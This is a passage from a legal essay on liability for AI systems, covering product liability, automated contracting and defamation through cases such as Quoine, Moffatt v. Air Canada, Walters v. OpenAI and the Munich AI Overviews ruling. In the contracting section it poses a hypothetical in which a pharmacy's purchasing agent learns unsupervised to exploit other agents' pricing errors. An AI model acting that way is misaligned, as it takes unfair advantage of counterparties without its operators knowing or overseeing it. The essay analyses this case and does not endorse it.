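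A high failure rate can make a product defective before it fails. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that if a series of pacemakers had an abnormally high risk of failure, a court could treat any pacemaker in the series as defective without proof that the individual device had a fault. Every copy of a program is in effect part of one series, so a patient who proves that the checker fails too often may make later claims much easier.

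### Compared with what?

A failure rate can be too high only in comparison with something, so whether the dose checker looks safe or dangerous at 100 errors a year depends on the alternative.

| Alternative | Errors in two million answers | The dose checker is |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists working alone | 400 | Safer |
| A rival model that errs once in 50,000 answers | 40 | Less safe |
| The same checker with a recalculation program | 20 | Less safe |
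| A complete and correct rule table | 0 | Less safe |

Suppliers will prefer to compare the AI with people, but, as in negligence, that comparison is a weak answer to a claim that they could have made the product safer. A seat belt saves many lives, but its maker would still be liable if the buckle sometimes came open and a better one cost a few cents more.

The risk-utility test compares the product with a safer version of itself. A checker without the recalculation program would probably be defective by the same calculation used in negligence, but the patient doesn't have to show that the supplier was careless in leaving the program out.

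A rival model is a less useful comparison. If the best product on sale set the standard, every other model would become defective whenever a developer released a better one, which now happens every few months. The rival's record is still evidence of what is possible. A rule table is a fair comparison only where somebody could write one. Nobody could write one for summarising patients' histories, so a court would have to compare a tool that does this with people, other models or a safer version of the tool itself.

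### Europe's new directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old law. The new directive covers all software, including AI systems, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

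Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property that isn't used only for professional purposes. A patient harmed by an overdose can therefore claim, but a pharmacy chain that loses sales because the checker blocks safe prescriptions can't. A contract can't limit the supplier's liability to the patient, so "as is" terms are no defence.

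The developer of the underlying language model may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product, for example because the supplier used a general-purpose model for arithmetic without checking the result. Free and open-source models supplied outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a firm that builds a commercial product on one is liable for the model's defects.

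Under the directive's recitals, information is not a product, so it is unclear whether a system that outputs only text can be defective because the text is wrong. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), a newspaper had published a column advising readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was not part of the paper itself. A chatbot that gives a bad home remedy looks similar, so its developer will probably cite this case. The dose checker is more like a blood pressure monitor that shows the wrong number, because the patient's complaint is that the program miscalculated.

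### Surprises, warnings and learning

Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the product's ability to keep learning after sale, if it has one. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as in the recitals' example of a smoke alarm, courts must also consider its failure to do so. A dose checker is meant to prevent wrong doses, so this factor makes it harder for the supplier to dismiss a double dose as an acceptable exception.

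Article 7 also settles one of the comparisons in the table: a product is not defective solely because a better one exists.

An on-screen notice that the checker may make mistakes won't protect the supplier from liability. According to recital 31, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Under the same recital, a user's lapse of concentration is foreseeable misuse. A pharmacist who stops checking doses closely after seeing thousands of correct ones is a clear example.

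Under Recital 32, a maker that designs its product so that it can develop "unexpected behaviour" remains responsible for any harm that results. The patient must still prove a defect, not just a harmful surprise, because the binding articles require it and recitals only help courts interpret them. The recital's sentence on unexpected behaviour also follows one about products that learn after sale, so it may not apply to a fixed model that draws its answers at random. That probably doesn't matter, because the directive provides no defence for products that are merely unpredictable.

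A maker can be liable for longer if its product keeps learning after sale. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, but under recital 40 a product that changes substantially through continuous learning counts as newly supplied when it changes. Suppose the supplier sells a checker for adults in 2027, and by 2031 it has learned from pharmacists' notes to recommend doses for children, which nobody foresaw in the original risk assessment. People could then bring claims about the changed version until 2041 instead of 2037. Ordinary drift in accuracy might not count as a substantial change.

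A maker can usually defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, updates or a substantial change under the maker's control. A supplier that leaves the checker's learning switched on therefore can't use this defence for a defect that comes from what the checker learned after the sale.

### When nobody could have found the defect

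The most important remaining defence, in Article 11, lets a maker escape liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the particular maker knew.

This excuse is much narrower than unforeseeability in negligence. Suppose the checker doubles doses when a pharmacist types "renal impairment", and no reasonable supplier would have thought to test that phrase. The supplier might defeat a negligence claim, but the defect was discoverable because one test would have revealed it.

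The blood case suggests that a supplier would fail if it argued that no test can identify every future error. The judge held that the defence was no longer available once the risk was known, even though nobody could tell which bags were infected. The risk that language models give wrong answers is already known, so the same reasoning would rule out the defence for nearly all ordinary errors. The defence might still be available for a new kind of failure that surprised specialists as much as emergent misalignment did in early 2025.

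Even then, the defence may not last, because it also depends on what becomes known while the maker still controls the product. A maker that can send out updates keeps control. If researchers report a new kind of failure in 2028, a supplier that still runs its 2027 model can't rely on what people knew in 2027.

Article 18 also allows countries to deny the defence, either by keeping older national rules or by introducing new ones for specific types of product, if the new rules are proportionate and serve the public interest. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg denied the defence for all products, and Spain denied it for food and medicines. A government could now do the same for medical AI. Apart from exceptions like this, national laws may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the directive.

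Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. The German parliament was due to vote on the government's bill on 8 October, two months before the deadline (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

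### Do hand-written rules face a harsher test?

The directive applies the same definition of a defect to both versions of the dose checker, but Lerch argues that this kind of law may treat the rule table more strictly.

German courts, like American ones, weigh the cost of a safety measure against the harm it would prevent. A known bug in a hand-written rule usually costs very little to fix, so leaving it in fails this test if it could injure someone. Lerch doubts that the supplier can also count the cost of finding the bug, because European law treats undiscovered defects under the state-of-the-art defence, where cost is irrelevant. Courts will nearly always conclude that somebody could have found the bug, so in practice any hand-written rule that affects safety has to be correct.

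The maker of a large neural network can only test it, so a court can demand only a reasonable amount of testing and may tolerate some failures. Lerch draws here on the American law professor Mark Geistfeld, who distinguishes an autonomous car's learned driving from the coded rules that constrain it, such as stopping at every stop sign. If only the rules have to be correct, makers have a reason to use fewer of them, so Lerch worries about "a race to the bottom of quality standards".

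The supplier of the rule table would then be liable for the missing row, while the supplier of the language model could answer the same complaint with its test results. But Lerch limits the argument in two ways that largely prevent this. Approximation is acceptable only if a correct program would cost too much or take too long to run. For example, no known method can efficiently find the shortest route through a large number of cities, so people can't expect a delivery app to find it every time. Halving a dose doesn't meet this condition, because a program can do it correctly with little expense or time.

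Makers should also write explicit rules for any behaviour the law requires. German law requires an autonomous car to put itself into a state of minimal risk if it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. Lerch thinks it would not be enough to train the car to do this and hope it always does.

With these limits, a maker can't escape strict standards by choosing machine learning for a task that a hand-written program could do well. The maker gets more lenient treatment only where no good hand-written program is available, and there it has almost no choice between machine learning and hand-written code.

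Lerch's argument is weakest where it ignores the cost of finding a bug in hand-written software but lets the maker of a learned system argue about how much testing was reasonable, because perfect testing is impossible. Perfect testing is just as impossible for a large hand-written program, so a court could fairly treat both kinds of search alike, which would remove much of the legal difference between the two kinds of software. Lerch was also writing about the 2022 proposal for the directive. The final version makes defects easier to prove in technically complex cases and gives machine learning as an example, so it may favour people injured by learned systems.

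### Britain and China

The new directive doesn't apply in England, where the Consumer Protection Act still follows the 1985 directive and, in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view, probably doesn't cover pure software. If the supplier sells the same app in Munich and Manchester, a German patient can rely on the new directive's rules once they are in German law, while an English patient will probably have to prove negligence. The Law Commission began reviewing the Act in 2025, including whether it suits software and AI.

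A Chinese court has gone further in rejecting strict liability. According to press reports from January 2026, a man asked a chatbot about a university and received wrong information about its campus. The chatbot also offered him 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong. He sued the provider in the Hangzhou Internet Court and lost. The court reportedly treated generative AI as a service, so he had to prove fault. It found that the provider had taken reasonable care, partly by warning users about mistakes, and held that the chatbot's offer did not bind the company.

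One of the court's reported reasons was that a chatbot's answers have no specific purpose and no practical quality standard. That is reasonable for a general assistant, but a dose checker has one purpose, and its answers can be judged against a written dosing guide. The man also suffered no physical injury, so he would have had no claim under the European directive either.

### Is a chatbot a product in the United States?

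American courts have long distinguished products from the ideas they contain. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It also suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product. The dose checker is much more like a chart than a book. A chatbot that people use for conversation is harder to classify.

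*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent test of this question. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, and others including Google, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the product liability claims to continue where they arose from the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Garcia had objected to what the chatbots wrote, but she also alleged that the app didn't check users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and had no way to filter out indecent content. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects.

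An injured person in Florida would therefore do better to base a claim on the system that produced a wrong output than on the output itself. For the dose checker, the claim would target the missing recalculation step, not the number 300. Conway also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the underlying model and helped to integrate it. Developers of general-purpose models could face similar claims.

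The ruling has limited weight because a judge at this stage has to assume that the claimant's allegations are true. No jury decided whether the app was defective. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the two companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several such lawsuits. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) adds that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case.

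The question is now before other courts. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) combines California lawsuits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, into one coordinated proceeding. It covers twelve lawsuits, according to the National Law Review. In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

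Google's argument in a similar case is the one most closely related to randomness. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google asked a California court in May to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, partly because a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" don't suit product liability. Varying output makes it hard to call any single answer a manufacturing defect, but it is a poor reason to exempt the design from product liability. The rule table with the 20 virtual coins also has varying outputs, and the line of code that tosses the coins would plainly be a defect.

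Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, thinks free speech may turn out to be the more important issue. Calvert believes the First Amendment protects what chatbots write, and if it does, most claims over their words would fail, including negligence claims. Conway wrote only that she was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that Character.AI's output was speech. Arnold & Porter, a law firm that defends companies, observed in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (February 2026) that US courts had not adopted any general theory of what makes AI defective.

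### The Autopilot verdict

*Benavides v. Tesla* dealt directly with whether the product was defective, because nobody disputes that a car is a product. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

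The judge rejected the manufacturing defect claim before trial, leaving the claims about design and warnings, so the claimants didn't need to show why the software failed to react to that particular SUV. They argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, did too little to keep them attentive and exaggerated what the system could do. These arguments concern decisions made by people at Tesla and don't depend on whether the software was learned or hand-written.

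In August 2025, the jury held Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it.

Tesla appealed, and several outside groups filed briefs supporting it in July. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), the Chamber's coalition objects to a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". This is another dispute about what the product should be compared with. Common practice is relevant evidence, but if it were decisive, a whole industry could avoid liability by leaving out the same cheap safeguard.

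The other briefs focus on the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that they have no legal basis when the driver was mainly to blame. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

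Tesla's $42.6 million in compensation was 33% of a total of about $129 million. Under Article 13 of the European directive, a third party's carelessness doesn't reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the injured person. Had the directive applied, Tesla would have owed the two bystanders the full amount and could then have tried to recover some of it from the driver. The dose checker's supplier would likewise have to compensate the patient in full, even if the pharmacist had been careless.

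## Is a company bound by what its AI system says or agrees to?

An AI system can cause a loss without injuring anyone, for example by agreeing to sell something at an absurd price or telling strangers that an honest business is a scam. A court then has to decide whose agreement or statement it was. In one of the leading cases on agreements, the judges expressly relied on the program being deterministic.

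### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal decided *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own trading program did about 98% of the market-making there, which means keeping up a supply of offers so that other people can trade. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the program. The program could no longer get outside prices, so it stopped making new offers for Ether, a cryptocurrency, and the old ones ran out over the next six days.

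Two customers had borrowed Ether. With so few offers left, the exchange's software calculated that they might not be able to repay, so it automatically bought Ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Maxime Boonen, one of its directors, had written its program to use a price he had typed in, 10 bitcoin for 1 Ether, when it found too few offers to calculate one. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

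B2C2 sold about 309 Ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. But its terms described a filled order as "irreversible", and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

### Whose knowledge counts?

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because of a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what the other side knew when the parties made the contract, and nobody at B2C2 knew at that moment that there was a contract.

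In 2019 the trial judge dealt with this by asking what the programmer knew when he wrote the relevant part of the program. The Singapore Court of Appeal agreed by four to one. A deterministic program does what its programmer made it do, so anyone who wants to know why it quoted 10 bitcoin has to find out what Boonen was thinking. The majority added that anything he or B2C2 learned before the trades would also count, so a trader who discovers that a program is profiting from someone's error can't leave it running and then claim not to have known.

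The majority therefore asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of them. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had not. He had lowered the fallback price twice, and he mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something extraordinary happened. He would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to know of the customers' mistake.

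The majority also thought the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which is not a mistake about a term of the contract. So the trades stood, and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling them.

Quoine wanted the court to imagine the two sides meeting face to face on a trading floor, where nobody would have agreed to such a price. The majority called this "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to trade without such a meeting.

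Lord Mance dissented, and thought the majority's approach was the artificial one. He would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades, and he found the answer in an email B2C2 sent Quoine at 6.15 the next morning, headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them don't accept the risk of being held to trades caused by an obvious malfunction. He would have let Quoine undo the trades, at least where no innocent third party had since acquired the bitcoin.

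Lord Mance's answer seems fairer on these facts, since B2C2 knew within hours that it had received a windfall. But this case is easy because the price was 250 times too high. If the price had been 20% too high, a court would have to decide whether the trade was an error or just a bad bargain, and traders couldn't rely on a completed trade until somebody had reviewed it.

### When nobody chose the price

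The Singapore Court of Appeal described a deterministic program as repeatable and as doing just what its programmer told it to do, without developing responses of its own, as if the two descriptions were equivalent. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the case's implications, also combines the two, describing deterministic algorithms as applying pre-programmed rules.

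A language model on a fully repeatable server fits the first description but not the second. Conversely, suppose Boonen had written a line that chose at random between 9 and 10 bitcoin. The program would no longer be deterministic, but his reasons would still explain both prices. The court's reasoning therefore depends on a person having chosen the output, and would still apply if chance played a part.

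Neither court decided how the law applies to machine-learning systems. The trial judge expected the law to develop, especially for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". The majority on appeal limited its rule to deterministic algorithms.

Suppose the pharmacy chain's ordering agent and a wholesaler's sales agent both run on language models. The sales agent offers the chain's agent 1,000 packs of insulin at 40 cents each instead of 40 euros, a price nobody at the wholesaler chose. The chain's agent accepts, so the chain owes 400 euros for insulin worth 40,000. Under the majority's approach, the wholesaler can escape the contract only by showing that somebody on the chain's side had the necessary knowledge.

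It isn't clear whose knowledge that would be. The firm that trained the model has never considered the price of insulin. An employee of the chain told the agent to buy at the lowest price available, which is an ordinary instruction. If the employee had told it to look for suppliers' typing errors, that would be good evidence against the chain. The chain's position would also be weak if a manager had read the agent's logs, noticed that this wholesaler's agent sometimes dropped two zeros, and said nothing.

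But if the chain's agent learned by itself to save money by exploiting other agents' errors, and nobody checked, then no person knew of the error and the chain would keep the insulin. Two academics whom the majority quoted had warned that a rule based on what the parties know when they contract could let anyone who trades by algorithm escape the law of mistake altogether. The majority answered that objection by looking at what the programmer knew, which works only if the programmer had a reason for the output.

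It wouldn't be enough that the chain knew sales agents sometimes get prices wrong. Boonen had realised that an error might be one cause of a trade at his fallback price, but the judges still found that he lacked the relevant knowledge. In negligence, by contrast, knowing a failure rate can be enough to require a firm to take precautions.

Lord Mance's test applies without change to the mispriced insulin, because a reasonable buyer would recognise a price of 40 cents as an error, whoever or whatever had produced it. If courts have to apply the law of mistake to agents whose behaviour is learned, they will probably move towards his test.

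The wholesaler could instead argue that it never agreed to the sale. The majority held that two programs can form a contract even if neither party knows about it, at least "within the ambit of their programmed parameters". Under the Ohio statute reproduced in Trellis' *Section 1306.13 Automated transaction*, electronic agents can likewise form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. If the wholesaler had told its agent never to sell below 30 euros, it could say that 40 cents was outside those parameters, but if it set no minimum, it is hard to see what limit the agent broke.

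### The UN's rule on unexpected actions

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024. It is a template for national laws and binds nobody until a country enacts it. The model law covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems.

Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on a different procedure. This doesn't change merely because "the outcome was unexpected", so the offer of insulin at 40 cents is the wholesaler's offer. Article 7 doesn't determine whether the wholesaler has to honour it. The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the model law explains that the article links an output to a person and leaves the consequences to other rules, such as the law of mistake.

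Article 8 supplies one such rule, which countries can adopt or leave out. The other party can't rely on a system's action if two conditions hold:

- the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it

The insulin example probably meets both conditions, as does the offer by a chatbot in Hangzhou to pay a user 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong. The provider had no reason to expect the chatbot to make such an offer, and the user could hardly have thought the provider had reason to expect it.

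Lawyers could still argue over *Quoine* under Article 8. The customers could not reasonably have expected to buy Ether at 250 times its price, but it is unclear whether B2C2 could "reasonably be expected to have known" this while its staff were asleep. Under the guide, the test is what a reasonable person "in the same situation" would have known. B2C2 keeps the bitcoin if that person is assumed to be asleep too, but if the person is assumed to be looking at the trades, the result is the one Lord Mance reached. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when a machine acts for it, but left the matter to judges.

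The first condition may also become harder to meet. A wholesaler that uses a language model to set prices knows that the model will occasionally set a wrong one, so the chain might argue that the wholesaler should have expected a wrong price. The better reading is that the condition is about whether the wholesaler could have expected this particular action, a sale at a hundredth of the price. The guide supports this reading, describing unexpected actions as outcomes that the party would have rejected, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms, had it known about them from the start.

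Businesses can avoid most of these problems by writing their own rule. For example, a wholesaler and a chain could agree that either may cancel an order within a day if the price is less than half the previous month's average. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard terms for firms that use automated contracting, though the European Law Institute had not adopted it as of May. Consumers dealing with a company's chatbot can rarely negotiate such terms.

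### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a dispute over a bereavement fare. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but the words "bereavement fares" in the same answer linked to a page that said the airline gave no reductions after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

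Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It didn't explain why. The tribunal took it to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was simply part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. (The argument would have been just as odd about a person, because companies generally answer for what their employees tell customers at work. California's section 1714.46 now bars something very similar.)

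Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and are harmed by. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada argued that the right information was elsewhere on its website, but it didn't explain why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another, or have to check one against the other.

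The tribunal awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The award in effect made the airline honour the chatbot's promise, although the claim was for careless information, not breach of contract.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, though people often cite the case as one about AI. The conversation took place on 11 November 2022, nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the answer may well have been a script that an employee wrote. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, but if the answer was scripted, it may not have been a step at all. The tribunal's reasoning would apply to a scripted or a generative chatbot, because it depends on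 whose website the customer was using.

Even so, the decision is weak authority. The tribunal handles small claims, an employee represented the airline, and the airline didn't supply the contract terms it wanted to rely on. Hedley (2024), in an email to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. This is clearest in the finding of carelessness. The tribunal didn't discuss what testing a reasonable airline would have done, and seems to have inferred carelessness largely from the fact that the answer was wrong. A larger company with records of its testing could make that inference much harder to draw.

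### Google's AI Overviews

Moffatt was the person the chatbot misled. When an AI system makes a false statement about someone, that person usually hasn't relied on the statement, and complains instead about what other people might believe.

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled on a claim by a publishing house and its subsidiary. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, a summary shown with the search results, then said that yes, the business was known for dubious practices. It also said the publisher lured customers into subscriptions and changed its name to avoid detection. The system had apparently mixed the publisher up with other companies. One of its sources was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

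Google argued that it was only running a search engine. Under German case law, a search engine is liable for content on other people's websites only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The court held that this protection did not apply because the overview was Google's own statement. The overview had its own wording and structure, beginning with "yes" and ending with advice on what victims should do. Most importantly, it contained claims that were in none of the pages it linked to. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

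The court gave practical reasons too. A search engine can't investigate every website it finds, but Google can compare an overview with the pages it is based on. People need search engines to use the internet, but they can manage without AI summaries. And if Google were not responsible, the publisher might have nobody to sue, because none of the linked websites had made the false claims.

Google also said that users could see the links and knew they should check AI-generated text. The court accepted that users could check, but held that people don't escape liability for a false statement just because a reader could have disproved it. German courts already apply this to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the headline. The overview made sense by itself and carried no notice that it might be unreliable. The court added that the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google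 claimed for it if everyone had to check every link.

The publisher wanted an order to stop rather than compensation. German law grants such an order against whoever causes the interference, whether or not they were at fault, so it didn't matter whether Google had been careless or had known about the text. The court suggested that Google might have to check a particular statement only after somebody complains, but it didn't have to decide this, because the publisher had complained on 2 February and a similar text had appeared again on 10 February.

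Randomness came up only at the end, and it counted against Google. Google showed that its overviews varied and that the disputed text no longer appeared. The court replied that, given how the algorithms worked, nobody could rule out the text reappearing. This was more an extra reason than a decisive one, because German courts usually want a formal promise, backed by a penalty, even from someone who has deleted a page written by hand.

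Google now risks a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach of the order. It can't guarantee what a language model will write, but it can stop overviews from appearing in searches for this publisher. German courts fine a firm for a breach only if it was at fault, so Google's precautions could still affect whether it is fined.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, but the court found that the overview in this case did not (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). The order is interim and comes from a court of first instance, and Google said in June that it would appeal (*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

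### Walters v. OpenAI

A year earlier, a trial court in Georgia reached the opposite result in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun rights group. ChatGPT wrote that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon found out that the accusation was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on several grounds, each enough to defeat his claim.

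One reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI warned in its terms and on the screen that ChatGPT could be wrong. Riehl had also received a reply during the conversation that ChatGPT couldn't open the link he gave it, and he had the real document to check the output against.

The claim also failed for lack of fault. American defamation law requires at least carelessness, and Walters had not shown what a reasonable developer would have done differently. Since he was a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. Walters pointed out that OpenAI knew ChatGPT made things up, but the judge held that knowing that mistakes are possible is very different from knowing that a particular statement is probably false.

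Finally, Walters had suffered no loss, because the only person who read the statement didn't believe it.

### Why did the results differ?

| | Moffatt | Munich publisher | Walters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who complained | The person misled | The business described | The person described |
| What they wanted | Money | An order to stop | Money |
| Did they have to prove fault? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did the reader get a warning? | None that the tribunal mentions | No | Yes, several |
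| Did anyone believe it? | Yes | Any searcher might have | No |

The rules on fault probably explain the outcomes better than any feature of the three systems does. If Walters had asked a Munich court to order OpenAI to stop, it would not have mattered how careful OpenAI had been. If the publisher had sued Google for damages in Georgia, it would have had to prove fault. But it would have had a better chance than Walters, because it had told Google about the error and similar text appeared again, whereas Walters had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

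Unpredictability helps a defendant most where the claimant has to prove what somebody knew. OpenAI could truthfully say that nobody there knew what ChatGPT would write about Walters, as B2C2 could say that nobody there knew about the customers' mistake. A newspaper usually can't say this about an article its own reporter wrote and its editor read. So a rule like actual malice, which American courts designed to protect human speakers who make honest mistakes, protects a language model's developer almost automatically, at least until somebody complains.

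The warnings and the readers also differed. Moffatt could have clicked on a link to the correct rule, the searchers could have clicked on the sources, and Riehl had the lawsuit. The reader's ability to check the answer helped only OpenAI. Riehl was a journalist testing a general-purpose tool whose limits he had already seen, while Moffatt was asking a company about its own prices. A passenger has good reason to treat such an answer as definitive.

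A notice saying "this chatbot may make mistakes" would therefore protect Air Canada less than it protected OpenAI. It might persuade a court that the passenger should have checked, but an airline that invites customers to ask about fares can hardly expect them to ignore the answers. A specific warning, such as "only our staff can confirm a refund", has more effect. No warning can protect a company against readers who never see it, for example when a user copies the false statement into an email without the warning.

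Warnings can matter more for statements than they do in European product liability, because they can change what a reader reasonably understands a statement to mean. In European product liability, a warning can't make a defective product safe. For example, warning that a dose may be wrong doesn't change its effect on the patient.

### Who publishes an AI system's words in England?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applies existing English law to AI, so it treats false statements by a chatbot under the ordinary rules on negligent misstatement and defamation.

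Negligent misstatement covers cases like Moffatt's. The claimant usually has to show that the defendant took responsibility for the accuracy of the information and that relying on it was reasonable. A disclaimer can prevent the claimant from showing either. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the case that established this kind of claim, the claimant lost because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility". But a business can rely on such a notice only if it is reasonable, and in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989) the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor use one against the buyer of a modest house. An airline's customer looks more like that buyer than the commercial firm in *Hedley Byrne*.

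A defendant is liable for defamation only if it published the statement. English courts have generally required some knowing involvement in publishing the words, which is hard to show when nobody at the company has seen them. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), the High Court held that Google had not published the extracts in its search results, because its software produced them automatically in response to whatever users typed. Google would no doubt say the same about its AI Overviews. The Munich court would answer that an overview contains newly generated text, whereas a search extract repeats someone else's words. An English judge could accept either argument.

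A company that puts a chatbot on its own website to speak for it would find it harder to deny being the publisher. Any company is in a weaker position after a complaint, because it then knows about the words and can remove them. In *Tamiz v Google* (2013), the Court of Appeal thought Google might arguably have become a publisher of comments on a blog it hosted after it had been told about them and had time to act.

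If OpenAI did count as the publisher, an English court would not ask whether it had been careless, because defamation in England doesn't normally require fault. Walters would probably still have lost, because since 2013 a claimant has had to show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation, and the only person who read this one didn't believe it.

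## How can a failure be proved if it cannot be repeated?

In the cases about chatbots' statements, nobody disputed what the chatbot had written. A patient who was given an overdose may have no record of what the dose checker showed. Suppose it showed 300 milligrams, but when the pharmacist types the same note the next day, it shows 150.

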